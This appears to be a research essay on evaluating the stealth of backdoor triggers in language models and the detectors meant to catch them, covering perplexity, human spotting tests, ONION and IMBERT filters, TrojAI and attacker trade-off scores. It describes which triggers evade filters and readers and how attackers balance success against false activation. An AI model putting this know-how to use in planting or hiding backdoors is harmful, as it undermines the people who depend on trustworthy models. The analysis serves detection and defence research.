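Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, give the example of "the apple is red", which gets a higher probability than "red the apple is". For a text of $N$ words,

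$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Unusual wording raises it.

Perplexity is an average over words, so adding one unlikely word raises it much less in a long text than in a short one. Suppose a trigger word has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and every other word stays at 1 in 20. Adding the trigger to a 20-word sentence raises the perplexity from 20 to 30. Adding it to a 781-word article, the average length on CNN/DailyMail, raises it only to 20.2. A small change in an article's perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a one-word trigger is hard to see.

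Triggered text can also stand out by having lower perplexity than clean text. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, one set of triggered instructions had an average perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean ones. A gap that large could help a defender tell the two sets apart.

Researchers also count grammar errors with a program such as LanguageTool. To check whether the trigger has changed the article's meaning, they measure how similar the triggered text is to the original, for instance with BERTScore. This similarity is a poor measure of how noticeable the trigger is, because an editor who receives the triggered article has no original to compare it with.

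### A spotting test with human readers

Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models*, compared these automatic measures with human judgement. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 40 poisoned texts with 160 clean ones from AG's News, a collection of news items averaging 31 words. Annotators judged whether a person or a machine had written each text.

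The annotators spotted some of the triggers made of punctuation marks, even though their accuracy was 78.33% and always answering "a person" would have scored 80%. Their macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, was 61.91, compared with 44.4 for always answering "a person". Rare words were easier to spot, with an accuracy of 90.33% and a macro F1 of 84.80.

Neither score is the share of triggered texts that people caught. But if three annotators judged all 200 texts, each pair of scores in the study corresponds to exact numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns below come from those numbers.

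| Trigger | Perplexity | Grammar errors | BERTScore | Triggered texts spotted | Clean texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.39 | 1.18 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Rare word | 82.77 | 1.18 | 98.84 | 75% | 6% |
| Fixed sentence | 93.15 | 1.39 | 96.52 | 78% | 10% |
| Changed sentence structure | 312.01 | 5.15 | 85.00 | 58% | 10% |
| Punctuation, simple version | 91.42 | 1.21 | 98.24 | 37% | 6% |
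| Punctuation, full method | 87.07 | 1.18 | 98.25 | 32% | 10% |

People spotted the rare-word trigger three times out of four, even though it scored as the stealthiest on the automatic measures. They noticed changes to the sentence structure less often, and that trigger had by far the worst automatic scores.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the full method is stealthier because annotators' accuracy dropped from 82.33% to 78.33% between the two punctuation versions. On the reconstructed counts, the annotators made 24 more mistakes with the full method: they wrongly flagged 18 more clean texts but missed only six more triggered ones. Reporting the rates of false flags and missed triggers separately would have shown this.

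The question annotators answered was also an indirect measure of stealth, because a text can look machine-written without looking tampered with. A test for CNN/DailyMail would need full-length articles and a separate set of summaries to measure stealth in the triggered output.

### The word filter on CNN/DailyMail

Chen and colleagues tested their triggered inputs with ONION, the filter that Si and colleagues later used on altered summaries. It removes each word in turn and calculates

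$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. If $f_i$ is above a threshold, the filter treats the word as a possible trigger. Chen and colleagues report these results as recall:

| Dataset | Threshold 50 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 6 of 282 (2.1%) | 3 of 165 (1.8%) |
| English–Czech translation | 1 of 94 (1.1%) | 2 of 171 (1.2%) |
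| CNN/DailyMail | 2 of 51 (3.9%) | 0 of 17 (0%) |

Taken at face value, the CNN/DailyMail results are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 of 51 is 1.1% to 13.2%. For 0 of 17, the upper limit is 18.4%, so a filter that catches one trigger in six on average could still have caught none of the 17.

The denominators are also hard to explain. Recall divides by the number of triggered examples, which should not depend on the threshold, and neither 51 nor 17 matches the 120 benchmark articles that the researchers could trigger. The German and CNN/DailyMail denominators fall as the threshold rises, as they would if they counted flagged items. The percentages would then be precision rather than recall. But the Czech denominator rises from 94 to 171, and the number caught also rises, which a stricter threshold cannot cause on the same data.

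The thresholds may have been so high that the filter could flag almost nothing. Clean news items in Sheng and colleagues' test had an average perplexity of 47. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so removing a word from a text with that perplexity can lower it by at most 46. At a threshold of 50, the filter could not flag any word in such a text, however strange. If Chen and colleagues scored whole articles, a large drop would have been even less likely, because perplexity would have been averaged over hundreds of words.

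They give no false-alarm rate, the share of clean items that the filter flags. This differs from false activation, which is an error by the backdoor rather than the detector. Without the false-alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether a lower threshold would have caught more triggers without flagging too many clean items. At Si and colleagues' strictest setting, for example, the same filter flagged most of the altered summaries but also many of the originals.

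### A perplexity filter that did no better than chance

Jiang and colleagues did not run ONION, because it is slow on long texts and checks only one word at a time, while their triggers were whole sentences. The slowness is a real obstacle, since removing every word in turn from the CNN/DailyMail training articles would mean calculating about 224 million perplexities.

They instead computed each training sample's perplexity once, using a simple model that predicts a word from the few words before it, and discarded the 10% of samples with the highest scores. They chose 10% because that was their highest poisoning rate.

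| Trigger | Poisoned samples caught, BillSum | Poisoned samples caught, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 9–10% | 7–9% |
| Repeated rare word | 60–70% | 20–21% |

Discarding 10% of the samples at random would catch about 10% of the poisoned ones. The filter therefore did no better than chance against natural sentences, and slightly worse on XSum. Against the repeated rare word, it caught six to seven times as many poisoned samples as chance would on BillSum, and twice as many on XSum.

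Jiang and colleagues report only recall, but the false-alarm rate follows from the fixed cut. If $\pi$ is the poisoning rate and $r$ the recall, the share of clean samples discarded is

$$\frac{0.10-r\pi}{1-\pi}$$

On BillSum, recall for the repeated word was 70% at poisoning rates of both 1% and 10%. The consequences differ a great deal:

| Poisoning rate | Recall | Clean samples discarded | Share of discarded samples that were poisoned | Poisoned samples left |
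|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 9.4% | 7% | about 57 |
| 10% | 70% | 3.3% | 70% | about 570 |

At the higher rate, the filter leaves about as many poisoned pairs as Chen and colleagues used in their strongest attack on BART. Recall does not measure whether the backdoor survives retraining on the remaining data, which a defender would want to know.

The second filter, IMBERT, runs when the model is already in use. It removes the input tokens that receive the most attention, and the researchers let it remove as many tokens as the trigger contained. On BillSum, it caught 7% of the natural-sentence trigger's tokens at a 1% poisoning rate and 38–39% at rates of 5% and above. The trigger made up about 3% of an average input, so 39% is more than ten times what random removal would achieve. On XSum, it caught 4–6%, which is close to chance. Jiang and colleagues count both filters as ineffective.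 However, partial removal might still stop a backdoor from activating, and the share of tokens caught does not show whether it did.

Even if these filters caught nothing, that would not show that the poisoning is hard to detect in the training data. The poisoned summaries all contained the same medical passage, so at a 5% poisoning rate, more than 900 of the roughly 19,000 BillSum summaries would have shared it. Sorting the summaries alphabetically would have exposed them. Jiang and colleagues also note that a stronger language model might filter better but would need more compute.

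### Evaluating the detector as well as the attack

Evaluating a detector requires both its recall and its false alarm rate, because a filter that flags every input has a recall of 100%. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* reports both for the ONION filter, with a threshold set on clean text. ONION caught 78.5% to 83% of inputs with an inserted rare word and flagged 1.5% to 3% of clean ones, but it caught only 8% to 10% of inputs with an inserted sentence.

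*ConfGuard* (2025) also reports both rates, on a test set in which half the inputs contain a trigger. These rates are sound, but the even split can give a misleading idea of how many alarms are genuine. If a filter had 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, 98% of its alarms on the balanced test set would be genuine. On a CNN/DailyMail training set of 287,000 pairs with 574 poisoned, the same filter would flag about 459 poisoned pairs and 5,700 clean ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be genuine.

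Whether a 2% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on the use. Losing 2% of the training data would probably do little harm to a summariser, but a newsroom that summarises 1,000 articles a day would have to deal with about 20 false alarms daily.

*ConfGuard* counts an input as backdoored only if the output contains the attacker's full target. This definition suits a monitor meant to stop harmful outputs, since a trigger that fails does no damage. For a filter that cleans training data, every poisoned pair should count.

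Another approach is to fix the false-alarm rate first and then compare recall. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses 50 clean prompts to set a threshold that should flag about 5% of clean inputs. On other prompts given to unpoisoned models, the measured rate was 5.2% to 7.6%, fairly close to the target. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) also compares defences under a fixed false-alarm budget, and describes how they differ in what they flag and the access they need. ONION looks for suspicious words, while other methods test whether a model's predictions stay consistent when the input changes, or whether its stated reasoning supports its answer. An attack that evades one kind of check may therefore still be caught by another.

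*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Once a model had learned a simple backdoor well, several detectors scored above 0.94. On a harder backdoor, two of them fell almost to chance, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. A researcher who had tried only those two detectors might have called the harder backdoor undetectable.

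#### False alarms on unfamiliar models

Some detectors examine a whole model instead of individual inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest evaluation of these detectors, TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency. The evaluators kept their test models on a server that the competing teams could not inspect, and used another hidden set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test. They found that a technique developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another.

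The programme originally ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and later switched to AUROC. In a malware round, one detector had an AUROC of 0.72, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. It ranked models usefully, but its probabilities were far too confident. AUROC also has a weakness, because it averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms for practical use.

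A false-alarm rate may also apply only to models like those tested. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports on a detector whose published rate came entirely from models trained with one recipe. The detector flagged two of six clean models in a test that included different learning rates. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. But zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, so the corrected version needs a larger test.

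The clean models compared with a poisoned news summariser should vary in training length, learning rate and random seed. Otherwise a detector might only be detecting differences in training settings, rather than the backdoor.

### Combining success and stealth in one score

A single number makes attacks easy to rank. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, define one for text classifiers:

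$$C=\frac{1}{E\times S}$$

$E$ is the number of times the trigger must appear before the classifier changes its prediction, and $S$ is the share of the text's characters that those triggers take up. A higher $C$ is better for the attacker.

On Amazon reviews, the word "serendipity" needed 1.41 insertions on average, while one two-letter string needed 2.02. The word was more effective, but the string took up 1.9% of the text, compared with 5.0% for the word, so its combined score was 26.1, compared with 14.2 for the word. This ranking depends on treating length as a measure of stealth. Sheng and colleagues' annotators noticed most inserted rare words even though they were short, so a reader might well find two copies of a meaningless string more suspicious than one or two of an English word.

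TrojAI used a combined score, called fidelity, to rank methods for removing backdoors:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Quality}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Quality}_{\text{before}}}$$

For language models, quality was the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The entry with the lowest remaining ASR, 40.5%, came sixth out of seven because its models scored 25% on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four options. The winning entry left an ASR of 66% but kept MMLU at 58%. Multiplying the two factors rightly penalised a method that ruined the model, but it also gave first place to a method that left most of the backdoor's effect in place.

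The winner's fidelity was 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with the formula because 66% of attacks still succeeded, so the first factor cannot average more than 0.34. Reese and colleagues may have included clean models in the average. Readers can see the discrepancy only because the leaderboard also lists the separate scores.

### Quality thresholds and trade-off curves

A researcher can instead set a minimum quality and report the highest attack success among the models that meet it. The result then depends on the minimum. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's XSum experiments with different loss weights, at most 65.3% of triggered summaries were positive when ROUGE-1 on triggered articles had to be at least 40. Lowering the minimum to 39 raised this to 71.1%. With no minimum, the best result came from the model that had stopped summarising those articles. A minimum is easy to understand, but the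 researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

Limiting false activation can matter just as much. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, two attacks on the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had success rates of 98.5% and 99.0% on customer-support tickets, but false activation rates of 97.5% and 1.5%. The first model produced the target output almost every time, with or without the trigger. Its clean answers were also worse, with a METEOR score of 0.160, compared with 0.310 for the second model and 0.308 for an unpoisoned one.

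A curve avoids choosing one limit. The researcher trains each attack at several settings, such as different poisoning rates, and plots success against false activation. Two invented attacks might give these points:

| False activation rate | Success, attack A | Success, attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 70% |
| 1% | 75% | 78% |
| 4% | 92% | 80% |

When success is plotted against false activation, A's curve starts low and climbs steeply, while B's starts high and is nearly flat. The curves cross at a false activation rate somewhere between 1% and 4%.

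Now suppose a paper reduces each attack to its best value of

$$\text{score}=\text{success}-w\times\text{false activation}$$

With $w=1$, A scores 88 at its third setting and B scores 77 at its second, so A wins. With $w=10$, A's best score is 65 and B's is 69, so B wins. The larger weight might suit an attacker whose target output is an insult, since one false activation could lead someone to investigate the model. The smaller weight might suit an attacker who wants a slight change in tone, which could pass for an ordinary quirk.

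The graph should show summary quality separately, for example as a ROUGE score beside each point. If B lowered ROUGE-1 on triggered articles by six points and A lowered it by half a point, a two-point limit on the drop would rule out B at either weight.
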